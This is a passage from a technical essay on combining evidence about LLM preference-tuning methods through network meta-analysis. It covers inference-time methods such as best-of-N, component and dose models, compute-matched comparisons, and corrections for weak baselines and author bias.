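$$\eta_{jk}(x) = \mu_j + a\,x + b_k\,x + d_k$$

The feature might be the prompt's difficulty. The term $a\,x$ raises or lowers every method's chances alike, and $b_k\,x$ changes the advantage of method $k$ over the baseline. For the baseline itself, $b_k$ and $d_k$ are zero. Papers with raw results inform this equation directly. For a paper with only an overall win rate, the model averages the predicted probabilities over the distribution $f_j$ of the feature in that paper's prompts:

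$$\bar p_{jk} = \int \sigma\big(\eta_{jk}(x)\big)\, f_j(x)\, dx$$

Older methods inserted the average value of $x$ into the first equation, which gives the wrong answer because the curve $\sigma$ isn't a straight line. In the earlier example, the baseline has log odds of −2 on half the prompts and +2 on the rest, so the average is zero. Inserting that average gives a win rate of 73% for a method that adds 1 to the log odds on every prompt. Averaging the win probabilities over the prompts gives the correct rate of 61%.

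Software replaces the integral with an average over a modest number of points. The R package multinma uses 64 by default and warns if that is too few. The model becomes an ordinary regression on individual results if every paper supplies raw data, and a standard network meta-analysis if there are no covariates. It can also estimate effects for any mix of prompts, including one that no paper used. Ades and colleagues report that, in limited experience so far, the method has given more precise estimates than standard network meta-analysis and reduced heterogeneity.

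When a paper uses a public benchmark, $f_j$ is known exactly because the prompts are available, even if the paper releases nothing else. This is an advantage over medicine, where analysts usually have to reconstruct the distribution of patients' characteristics from published averages.

The method can adjust only for recorded features. Phillippo and colleagues state its main assumption, which is that no unobserved effect modifiers differ between the studies, or between the studies and the target. Analysts can look for violations by checking how much heterogeneity remains after adjustment. For alignment methods, the most troublesome features are probably the checkpoint, the preference data and the tuning, all of which are the same for every prompt in an experiment. To adjust for model size, the analyst would have to treat each trained model as the equivalent of a patient and collect results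 for many more models.

### What released outputs would allow

Per-prompt outputs are useful even without a multilevel model. If several papers released their AlpacaEval 2 answers, an analyst could have one judge score them all against the same opponent, which would remove variation due to different judges and opponents from the network.

A team could then choose the prompts that resemble its own users' requests and estimate the effects on those alone. If authors prefer not to release full outputs, win rates for a few agreed groups of prompts would still help. Network meta-interpolation uses such subgroup results to estimate each study's effect at a chosen mix of prompts, without assuming that a feature changes every method's effect equally, but it requires the subgroup results from every study.

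Li says that the raw evaluation outputs for the GSM8K experiments are public. Anyone could use them to compute the lenient scores missing from the paper, which are those for the 0.5B models and the retrained 1.5B and 3B models. These scores would show, without any new training, whether SimPO's deficit is really about the same at all four sizes.

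## Bringing inference-time methods into the network

The networks so far contain only methods that change a model's weights. A team with an SFT model could instead use an inference-time method, which leaves the weights alone but needs extra computation for every answer as long as the model is in use. It is hard to tell from the literature whether this works better than DPO, because researchers often compare an inference-time method only with ordinary sampling from the same model. A team can also apply these methods to a model already trained with DPO, so the two aren't always alternatives.

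### How the methods work

Best-of-N sampling returns whichever of N answers a reward model scores highest. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, keeps generating until an answer's score passes a threshold, so the number of answers varies from prompt to prompt.

Reward-guided decoding intervenes at every token. The main model gives each possible next token a probability, a second and often smaller model does the same, and the system samples from a weighted product of the two. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, write this as

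$$\pi_{\text{decode}}(t \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(t \mid s)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{r}(t \mid s)^{\beta}$$

where $t$ is the next token, $s$ is the text so far, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two models. The guide has to judge unfinished answers, which ordinary reward models don't learn to do. GenARM, an earlier method that *PARM* (2025) describes, gets round this by using a language model as the reward model. An answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so every token has its own share. Shen and colleagues object that such training can give high rewards to neutral words like "and". They prompt the frozen model to be helpful and then unhelpful, and give rewards only to tokens whose probabilities differ clearly between the two.

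Test-time revision works on whole answers. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes five answers and a reward model scores them. The model then writes a critique comparing the best and worst answers, turns the critique into instructions, and follows them to write five new answers. After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring of all 15 answers. With no rounds, the method is best-of-5. The method needs a model that can use the critiques. When Li and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward scores fell from round to round.

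### N is a dose

Suppose first that the judge is the same reward model that selects the answers. To compare best-of-N with a single answer, draw N + 1 answers from the model, give N of them to best-of-N and leave one for the opponent. Each answer is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The odds are N to 1 and the log odds are $\ln N$, which is 2.77 at N = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the corresponding win rate, $N/(N+1)$, is an upper bound. The actual rate is lower when the model tends to give the same answer repeatedly, because identical answers tie. If a model gives one of only two answers, each half the time, and ties count as half a win, best-of-N wins at most 75% of comparisons, however large N is.

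The same argument applies to two values of N. Best-of-N beats best-of-M with probability N/(N + M), so the effect is $\ln N - \ln M$. Best-of-64 therefore leads best-of-4 by 2.77, the same as best-of-16's lead over a single answer. This difference is far too large for best-of-64 and best-of-4 to share a node.

Most papers use a different judge, which disagrees with the reward model about some answers. The gain is then smaller, because some answers are selected for qualities that the reward model scores highly and the judge doesn't. The table gives win rates against a single answer, with log odds in brackets. The last two columns are invented examples. In the first example, the judge's and the reward model's scores follow correlated normal distributions, and the two agree on 70% of ordinary pairs of answers. In the second, they agree on all but 1% of answers, which the reward model ranks at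 the top and the judge ranks at the bottom.

| N | Judge is the reward model | Judge agrees on 70% of pairs | 1% of answers fool the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% (1.4) | 67% (0.7) | 77% (1.2) |
| 16 | 94% (2.8) | 78% (1.3) | 80% (1.4) |
| 64 | 98% (4.2) | 85% (1.8) | 52% (0.1) |

In the last column, the reward model agrees with the judge on 98% of ordinary pairs, yet almost all of the gain is gone by N = 64. With 64 draws, there is a 47% chance of getting at least one answer that the reward model overrates, and best-of-N always picks such an answer when there is one. At N = 100, the method would do worse than a single answer.

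Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a general bound on how far best-of-N's win rate can fall short of a better model's. One term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include an excellent answer. The other grows in proportion to N and to how often the reward model and the judge disagree on ordinary pairs. When N is chosen well, no other method that samples from the model and scores the results can guarantee a much better win rate. They also propose a safer variant, which draws many answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them. Extra draws do no harm in this variant, and M replaces N as the dose.

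An analyst could therefore describe best-of-N by the number of times N has doubled (two for best-of-4, four for best-of-16) and estimate one effect per doubling. With the reward model as judge, each doubling adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the log odds of winning. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for an independent judge. With a GPT-4-based judge, their revision method won 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60. Its lead in log odds fell from 0.63 to 0.30, so doubling N added about 0.33, a little under half the theoretical maximum. The test used a small sample of prompts, and a constant effect per doubling can't describe a gain that reverses as N grows. The node's definition should also include the reward model, since best-of-16 with a poor reward model is a different treatment from best-of-16 with a good one.

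### Studies that join the two literatures

To connect inference-time methods to the rest of the network, an analyst needs experiments that ran them and methods already in the network from the same checkpoint. Shen and colleagues did this with a LLaMA-7B SFT model. GPT-4o compared each method's answers directly with DPO's on 300 prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Ties count as half a win.

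| Method | Win rate against DPO | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% | −1.03 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.4% | −0.69 |
| CARDS | 41.6% | −0.34 |
| GenARM | 52.3% | 0.09 |
| LLMdoctor | 61.0% | 0.45 |

Of these inference-time methods, only the one the paper introduces clearly beats DPO. The paper reports error margins of 0.2 to 0.3 points for these win rates, but 300 prompts give a standard error of almost 3 points, so the margins must omit the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. The results therefore don't show a clear difference between GenARM and DPO. The LLMdoctor rows give win, tie and loss percentages to one decimal place, while most of the other rows give two. This may mean nothing, but it is a reason to ask whether the same team ran every comparison.

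Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of method under more closely matched conditions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on pairs of its own answers that a reward model had labelled, and used the same reward model to guide revision of the original SFT model's answers. The table also includes Meta's released Instruct model. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
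|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| SFT with DPO | 50.4 | 32.3 | 23.1 |
| SFT with revision | 69.7 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| Instruct | 59.0 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
| Instruct with revision | 69.5 | 39.1 | 48.5 |

Revision leads DPO by 0.82 in log odds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, but by only 0.03 on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. Much of revision's advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers. In a network of length-controlled win rates, this paper's results would make revision and DPO nearly equal.

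The paper's other results include average reward scores on two more datasets. These scores should stay out of a network because they come from the reward model that guided the revision, so a method that searches for high-scoring answers will do well on them regardless of what people would think of the answers.

### A best-of-N that belongs with the trained methods

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison to list "Best-of-N" among its winners, uses the name for best-of-N cloning rather than best-of-N sampling. Cloning generates several answers, selects the best and trains the model to imitate it. The trained model then writes one answer per prompt, with no extra compute at inference. An analyst who matched nodes by name would wrongly assign this result to the best-of-N sampling node.

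The study is valuable for the part of the network that covers training methods. Spangher and colleagues describe it as a benchmark of 17 algorithms, with over 3,500 training runs on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully and harmlessly. Every run started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already undergone SFT for the task. Some runs used a learned reward model. Others, on the summarization task only, used a rule that combined overlap with a reference summary and a length penalty. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings.

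The paper's abstract names IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent top performers. (REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm much older and simpler than PPO.) These are win rates over the SFT model on 200 prompts, in percent, according to a seven-billion-parameter judge:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
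| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

"Consistent" overstates how well the results agree across the two tasks. IPO is among the best methods on summaries but no better than SFT on the other task. Best-of-N cloning also falls behind on that task, where it does about as well as PPO. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so most of the order within the top group could be due to chance.

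Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, a true gap of 10 points between two methods appears as a gap of 4. They also collected new preferences during DPO training, so their DPO is a different node from DPO on a fixed dataset.

Imitation also loses some of the gain from best-of-N sampling. The best cloning run on summaries used N = 4. A perfect imitation of best-of-4 would beat SFT 80% of the time, as scored by the reward model used for the selection. The clone beat SFT 64% or 68% of the time, depending on the judge.

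### Splitting methods into components

A standard network treats "DPO with best-of-16" as one more node, unrelated to DPO and to best-of-16. Component network meta-analysis makes use of what the nodes have in common. With SFT and a single answer as the baseline, the model for the combination is

$$d_{\text{DPO+BoN16}} = d_{\text{DPO}} + d_{\text{BoN16}} + \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the interaction. The additive version of the model sets $\gamma$ to zero. Shared components then cancel, so an experiment that adds best-of-16 to a DPO model also shows what best-of-16 would add to an SFT model. Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer (2019), in *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions*, fit such models by weighted least squares, with a matrix of zeros and ones recording which components each treatment contains. They suggest entering a 2 for a doubled dose if it would have about double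 the effect. For best-of-N, the equivalent entry is the number of doublings.

To estimate $\gamma$, an analyst needs results for all four combinations, ideally from one checkpoint in one paper:

$$\gamma = \left(\theta_{\text{DPO+BoN16}} - \theta_{\text{DPO}}\right) - \left(\theta_{\text{BoN16}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

If any of the four arms is missing, the interaction can't be separated from the effects of the components. Even with all four, it is hard to estimate precisely. If the arms are independent and equally precise, the interaction's standard error is twice that of one arm. At the four-method network's standard error of 0.12 per arm, an interaction would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero.

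Li and colleagues' table has three of the four combinations of revision and DPO. Revision adds 1.07 on Arena-Hard to the SFT model but only 0.46 to the Instruct model, bringing them to nearly equal win rates of 69.7% and 69.5%. Taken at face value, that is an interaction of −0.61. But Meta built the Instruct model from a different SFT stage, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to preference training. The missing combination is revision applied to Li and colleagues' own DPO model. If the effects are additive, its win rate should be about 75%, whereas a result near 70% would suggest that revision makes DPO largely redundant. Testing this would require no new training because the model already exists.

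### Why the effects probably don't add up

DPO and an inference-time method should interact negatively when they use the same reward signal. DPO already moves the model towards answers with high reward, so selecting among its answers improves the reward less. DPO can also make the answers more alike. Li and colleagues found that reward scores varied less between repeated answers from the DPO and Instruct models than between those from the SFT model.

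Suppose that on some prompt the SFT model's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the DPO model's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore brings the SFT model to 1.77 and the DPO model to 1.88, and DPO's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.11.

Some head-to-head tests would hide this interaction completely. If the reward model that selects the answer is also the judge, best-of-16 beats a single answer from the same model 94% of the time, whether or not the model has had DPO. Even a tiny improvement counts as a full win, so the gain looks identical for both models and the effects appear to be additive. An interaction shows up only when all four combinations (with and without DPO, with and without best-of-16) are compared with a common opponent or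 with one another.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO versions of a four-billion-parameter model on formal reasoning, where software can check the answers. DPO improved the model's average accuracy and its consistency across attempts. But both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved 25 others and SFT alone solved 8. With enough attempts and a perfect checker to choose among them, the two versions would be nearly equal. Open-ended conversation has no such checker, so some of DPO's advantage may survive there.

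Positive interactions are possible too. Revision depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, so training that improves this ability could increase its effect.

### What the additivity test can miss

Rücker and colleagues test additivity by comparing how well the additive model and the standard network model fit the data. In their example of 22 treatments for depression, three combine a talking therapy with an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant). The additive model fitted somewhat worse, with a p-value of 0.08. They concluded that additivity seemed justified, but the support is weak because the data include only three combinations.

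The additive model changed individual estimates substantially. In the standard model, cognitive behavioural therapy with an SSRI had an odds ratio of 31 over placebo because of a single trial with 34 patients. The additive model corrected this fluke, reducing the odds ratio to a believable 3.9. It also raised the odds ratio for problem-solving therapy with an SSRI from 1.5 to 2.3. That may have obscured a real finding, because in the only trial of that combination, the response rate fell between the rates for each treatment alone.

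An alignment network will also have few combinations, so a test that finds no interaction is weak evidence that none exists. When DPO and best-of-N share a reward model, it seems better to include the interaction from the start, with a prior that favors negative values, and to report the additive result as a second analysis. If no paper reports all four combinations (neither method, each alone, and both), the prior alone will determine the estimated interaction, and analysts should state this with the results.

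### Reconnecting a split network

Components can also link groups of papers that have no method in common. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* mentions a review that used a component model to join four separate networks of treatments for peri-implantitis, a disease of the tissue around dental implants.

Suppose one group of papers compares DPO with SFT, using single answers throughout, and another compares best-of-4 with best-of-64 from the SFT model without reporting single answers. A standard network can't compare DPO with best-of-4 because no node appears in both groups, but a network can if it includes a dose term that gives every doubling of the number of samples the same effect. If best-of-64 beats best-of-4 by 0.8, each of the four doublings between them adds 0.2. Best-of-4 is two doublings above a single answer, so its effect over SFT is 0.4, which an analyst can compare with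 DPO's effect over SFT.

This approach assumes that the dose has the same effect where nobody measured it. In the earlier example where 1% of answers fool the reward model, best-of-64 is 1.1 worse than best-of-4. The same calculation would estimate the effect of best-of-4 at about −0.6, worse than a single answer, when its true effect is 1.2. Rücker and colleagues point out that additivity can't be tested in a disconnected network, because there is no standard model to compare with. One experiment comparing single answers, best-of-4 and DPO would remove the problem.

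### Comparing at equal compute

A network can show that best-of-16 beats DPO without showing that it is the better use of a budget. DPO has a large cost once, while inference-time methods have a smaller cost on every answer. Li and colleagues estimate that training their DPO model took 72,840 PFLOPs (a PFLOP here is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) and that revision takes 9.3 per query. They present this as a great saving, but the saving is gone after

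$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ queries}$$

The DPO model also uses compute to answer queries. At two operations per parameter per token, a 2,048-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.29 PFLOPs, which moves the break-even point to about 8,100 queries. The training estimate also seems to leave out the compute used to generate five answers to each of some 64,000 prompts for the preference pairs. At 2,048 tokens each, those answers would add about 92,000 PFLOPs and raise the break-even point to about 18,000 queries, which a busy service would still pass quickly.

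For best-of-N, the useful question is which N costs the same as DPO. Let $T$ be the training cost, $c$ the cost of one answer and $Q$ the number of answers the model will give in its lifetime. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the totals are equal when $T + Qc = QNc$, so

$$N = 1 + \frac{T}{Qc}$$

With $T$ = 72,840 and $c$ = 0.29, a team that expects 10,000 answers should compare DPO with best-of-26. At 100,000 answers, the fair comparison is with best-of-3 or best-of-4. Beyond about 250,000, the budget doesn't cover two draws per answer. If the model includes a dose term, an analyst can read off the effect of best-of-N at whichever N applies.

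Guided decoding takes much less compute when the guide is small. A seven-billion-parameter guide adds roughly 10% to the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for each answer. This extra compute would equal that of DPO training after about 2.5 million answers, or fewer if the compute used to train the guide is included. Shen and colleagues tested this combination on AlpacaEval 2 against a seven-billion-parameter SFT model. The guided 70-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5%, and a model of the same size trained with DPO had 82.0%.

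## Correcting for weak baselines and selective reporting

Much of the evidence on preference methods comes from papers that introduce a new one. The authors know their method well, may try many settings for it and want it to win, while a baseline such as DPO may get the settings from its original paper. A method therefore tends to look better in the paper that introduces it than in other people's experiments. Matching the checkpoint, data and judge doesn't solve this, because two arms can share all three and still be tuned unequally.

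### How the bias passes through a chain

Suppose that DPO and two newer methods, B and C, are equally good, but the paper introducing each newer method overstates its effect over DPO by 0.2 in log odds. This bias would turn a true win rate of 25% into a reported 29%. It is slightly larger than SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct in the paper that introduced SimPO.

An analyst who compares C with B through DPO gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which is correct. An analyst who compares either new method with DPO gets 0.2, which is wrong. If $g_B$ and $g_C$ are the amounts by which the two papers favor their own methods,

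$$\text{bias of C over B} = g_C - g_B, \qquad \text{bias of B over DPO} = g_B$$

A network can therefore put the new methods in the right order and still wrongly place all of them above DPO.

The biases cancel only if they are about equal. If a neutral team tested C, bias alone would put B 0.2 ahead of C. Biases can also accumulate. If C's paper compares it only with B and again overstates the effect by 0.2, the indirect estimate of C's advantage over DPO is 0.4 too high. A fourth method introduced against C in the same way would appear 0.6 ahead of DPO. Papers can therefore report steady progress even if no method has improved on the first.

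Whether an indirect comparison helps also depends on which arm causes the bias. If the paper introducing B uses a poorly tuned DPO baseline, its estimate of B's gain over the SFT checkpoint is right, but its estimate of DPO's gain is too small. An indirect comparison that takes DPO's gain over SFT from a more careful paper would then be more accurate than the direct one. If the paper instead reports B's luckiest run, B's gain over SFT is too large, and comparing through SFT doesn't remove the bias.

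### One team tunes eight methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose paper is one of the three in the four-method network, ran eight preference methods through the same pipeline. They started each method from the same SFT checkpoint and searched over learning rates and $\beta$. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why few teams tune competing methods this thoroughly.

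The table gives the best result for each method, in percent. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and the math figures are average accuracy on six problem sets.

| Method | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, math | Qwen 14B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
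| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Most of the advantages over DPO that earlier papers reported are missing here. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO leads DPO by 0.04 in log odds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.24 on Llama-3-Base in the SimPO paper, and it trails DPO on the smaller Llama and both Qwen models. No method beats DPO in the first column or the last two. This agrees with *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which earlier found that none of 20 DPO variants significantly beat plain DPO.

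Some differences between methods remain. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four methods have pointwise losses, which raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. On the larger Llama and on Mistral, every pairwise method beats every pointwise method on both benchmarks. The pairwise methods also differ from each other on Mistral, where SimPO reaches 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO reaches 15.9%, a gap of 0.42 in log odds. The paper's title calls the differences between these algorithms "a blur", which fits the pairwise methods on Llama better than it fits the results as a whole.

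ORPO was 0.47 behind DPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison from Llama-3-Base, but here it is 0.07 ahead. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the supervised part of ORPO's loss and added a $\beta$ that the original lacks. In a preliminary experiment on the larger Llama, the original one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. A version with a separate SFT stage, but without the tuned $\beta$, reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. The revised ORPO should therefore be a separate node from the original.

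It is tempting to conclude that Meng and colleagues neglected DPO, but the gains over SFT give a mixed answer:

| Gain over SFT (log odds) | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 1.71 | 2.17 |
| SimPO, Arena-Hard | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.45 | 1.21 |

On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead shrinks mainly because DPO does better in the later paper, as one would expect if the earlier DPO was undertuned. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's gain hardly changes and SimPO's falls. The two teams also used different Llama versions and SFT models, so differences in tuning may not fully explain the changes on either benchmark.

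### Whether a shared search is fair

A common search can itself favor some methods. DPO applies $\beta$ to whole answers and SimPO to averages per token, so the same number means different things in the two losses. A single list of values would suit one and cripple the other. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this by giving each method its own range of $\beta$, but their search was still uneven. These are the details for the larger Llama on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of settings worked out from the ranges they list:

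| Method | Settings tried | Best learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Best $\beta$ | Best score | Average of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 10 | 0.003 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 18 | 10 | 0.001 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | 24 | 5 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 3 | 0.003 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | 36 | 3 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 3 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
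| ASFT | 24 | 7 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The team seems to have picked the winning settings by their scores on the benchmark itself, which favors methods with more settings tested. If all of a method's settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 1 point, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.4 points with seven settings and 2.1 points with 36. This bias works slightly against SimPO. It can't explain why the pointwise methods did worse, since they had more settings tested than DPO.

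Several methods did best at the edge of the search range, which is more worrying. The learning rates ran from 3 to 10, in the table's units. DPO and IPO did best at the top of that range and three of the pointwise methods at the bottom, so a wider search might have improved any of them. On Qwen, SimPO's best $\beta$ at both sizes was 20, the largest value tried, so the limited search may partly explain its deficit on math.

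The last column suggests another problem with comparing best scores. ORPO has the highest best score but the lowest three-setting average of the pairwise methods, so its first place depends on one good run. A team that can do only a few runs might do better with IPO. The question that the network meta-analysis is meant to answer should therefore specify how much tuning the team can do.

Using published default settings is no fairer than running the same hyperparameter search for every method. Li used the defaults for the 20 variants because tuning each one would have multiplied the number of runs. AlphaPO, a variant that changes the shape of SimPO's reward, scored 8.1 points below DPO on GSM8K. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over both of AlphaPO's main parameters, its pairwise version scored only 1.5 points below DPO on the same test. Their larger model and different training data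 could also explain the smaller gap, but the defaults may well have been wrong for Li's task.

A fairer search would give every method the same number of runs but its own range of values, and would widen that range whenever the best value lies at its edge. The team would choose settings on separate validation prompts and use the benchmark only once, at the end.

### SimPO in its own paper and elsewhere

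Enough teams have compared SimPO with DPO for a rough check of whether teams' results are biased toward their own methods. Each figure is SimPO's lead over DPO in log odds, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are based on length-controlled win rates.

| Checkpoint and benchmark | SimPO's own paper | Other papers | Own minus average of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.24 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.20 |
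| Llama base model, Arena-Hard | 0.48 | 0.37, 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.18 | 0.15, 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

The four differences average 0.04, although those in the first two rows look like the invented bias of 0.2. Each lead has a standard error of 0.1 or more, so these results are compatible with no bias, but they can't firmly rule out a bias of 0.2.

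The last row shows that authors with no stake in either of two baselines can still tune one of them badly, which such a check can't detect. The 0.53 comes from Wu and colleagues, who introduced RePO, so SimPO and DPO were both baselines in their paper. Their DPO model scored 20.3%, compared with 26.8% for Meng and colleagues' version.

### Counts from other fields

The clearest counts of weak baselines come from fields with fixed datasets, where anyone can look up how well a method has done before. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert compared each paper's results with the best values other papers had recorded for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers analyzed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already on record when the paper came out. In 38.5% of cases, the better value would have closed at least half the gap between the method's reported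 score and the best score by any method.

The 67.1% figure overstates the problem because a paper with many results has many chances to include a low one. If a paper had 20 properly tuned baselines and each faced an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant shortfall would be about 40%. Ritzert made no correction for multiple tests, and treated any two unequal values as significantly different if neither had a standard deviation. The share of individual results with a significantly better earlier value, 16.8%, is more informative, though it still assumes that methods with the same name are the same method.

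Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have documented weak baselines for longer. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, tabulated results from 1998 to 2008 and found many claims of significant improvement but no overall gain on the standard test collections. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, looked at later papers that used Robust04, a collection from a 2004 evaluation. Of the 109 papers, a third used a baseline worse than the median system in that evaluation, and 60% reported a best result below that of a standard older method run with default settings.

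Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models still produce gains over a stronger baseline. They added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned older method, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM's original paper reported a rise in average precision from 0.255 to 0.279. On the stronger baseline, the rise was from 0.303 to 0.315, about half as large. The other four models might have done better in other implementations, but the result shows that a paper introducing a method can overstate a real improvement.

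*The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks* (Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury, 2026) analyzed 143 publications and found that retrieval systems with language-model components have scored about 20% higher on Robust04 since 2023. On a benchmark from 2020, they beat that year's best result by 8.8%. But Staudinger and colleagues also found signs that the models had seen some of the test material in pretraining. Scores fell when they removed the affected topics, and the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much of the progress was real.

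The mechanism should carry over to alignment papers, where researchers are just as free to choose and tune their baselines, but the percentages probably will not, because a low score for DPO may only mean a weaker checkpoint. Ritzert found fewer stale baselines on a group of datasets that already had a maintained leaderboard. This suggests that alignment would benefit from the nearest equivalent, a public record of DPO's gain over SFT on widely used checkpoints, with the data and judge fixed.

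Contamination is less of a threat to comparisons between alignment methods than to comparisons between systems from different years. If two methods start from the same weights, any test material in the earlier training data is the same for both, so much of the resulting advantage cancels when their scores are compared. It won't cancel if one method is better at bringing out memorized answers, as may have happened in the experiments that rewarded Qwen for wrong answers.

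### Adjusting the network

The extraction sheet already includes tuning effort. For every arm, the analyst should also record whether the paper's authors introduced the method and what they used to choose among settings. Some cases need judgment because, for example, a team that proposes a DPO variant may have less of a stake in plain DPO than in its own method, but more than in SimPO.

An analyst can then add a bias term to the model. Let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if method $k$ is paper $i$'s own and 0 otherwise:

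$$\text{log odds of method } k \text{ in paper } i = \mu_i + d_k + g\,z_{ik} + \text{error}$$

This is the earlier contrast-based model with one new term, in which $g$ is the average amount by which authors favor their own method. Medical statisticians use similar terms to adjust for optimism about new drugs. Estimating $g$ requires at least one method that both its inventors and another team tested. If every method appears only in its own paper, the model can't separate a method's real advantage from its authors' favoritism.

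In an invented example, the paper introducing method B reports that B is 0.40 ahead of DPO, a neutral team's paper reports that B is 0.20 ahead, and the paper introducing method C reports that C is 0.50 ahead. Each effect has a standard error of 0.10. The difference between the two results for B gives an estimate of 0.20 for $g$, which lowers C's lead from 0.50 to 0.30. But this estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so the standard error of C's lead rises to 0.17 and its 95% interval widens to between −0.04 and 0.64. The correction also assumes that the paper introducing C favors C as much as the paper introducing B favors B. A model that lets $g$ vary between papers relaxes this assumption but needs more papers.

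When the data provide little information about $g$, the analyst can fix it at several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes. In the four-method network, SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 0.33, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.53. Only Meng and colleagues were testing their own method, and their paper contributes a third of the estimate. If they favored SimPO by 0.2, the lead falls to 0.27, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.46. The bias would have to be 1.0 to eliminate the lead.

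Excluding their paper gives a lead of 0.26, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.50. Exclusion is simple and needs no estimate of $g$, but it assumes that the remaining papers are neutral, and it removes any method that only its inventors have tested. A milder option is to drop only the results for the authors' own method. For instance, an analyst could drop Meng and colleagues' SimPO result but keep their comparisons of DPO with KTO, provided that they tuned DPO and KTO about equally well.

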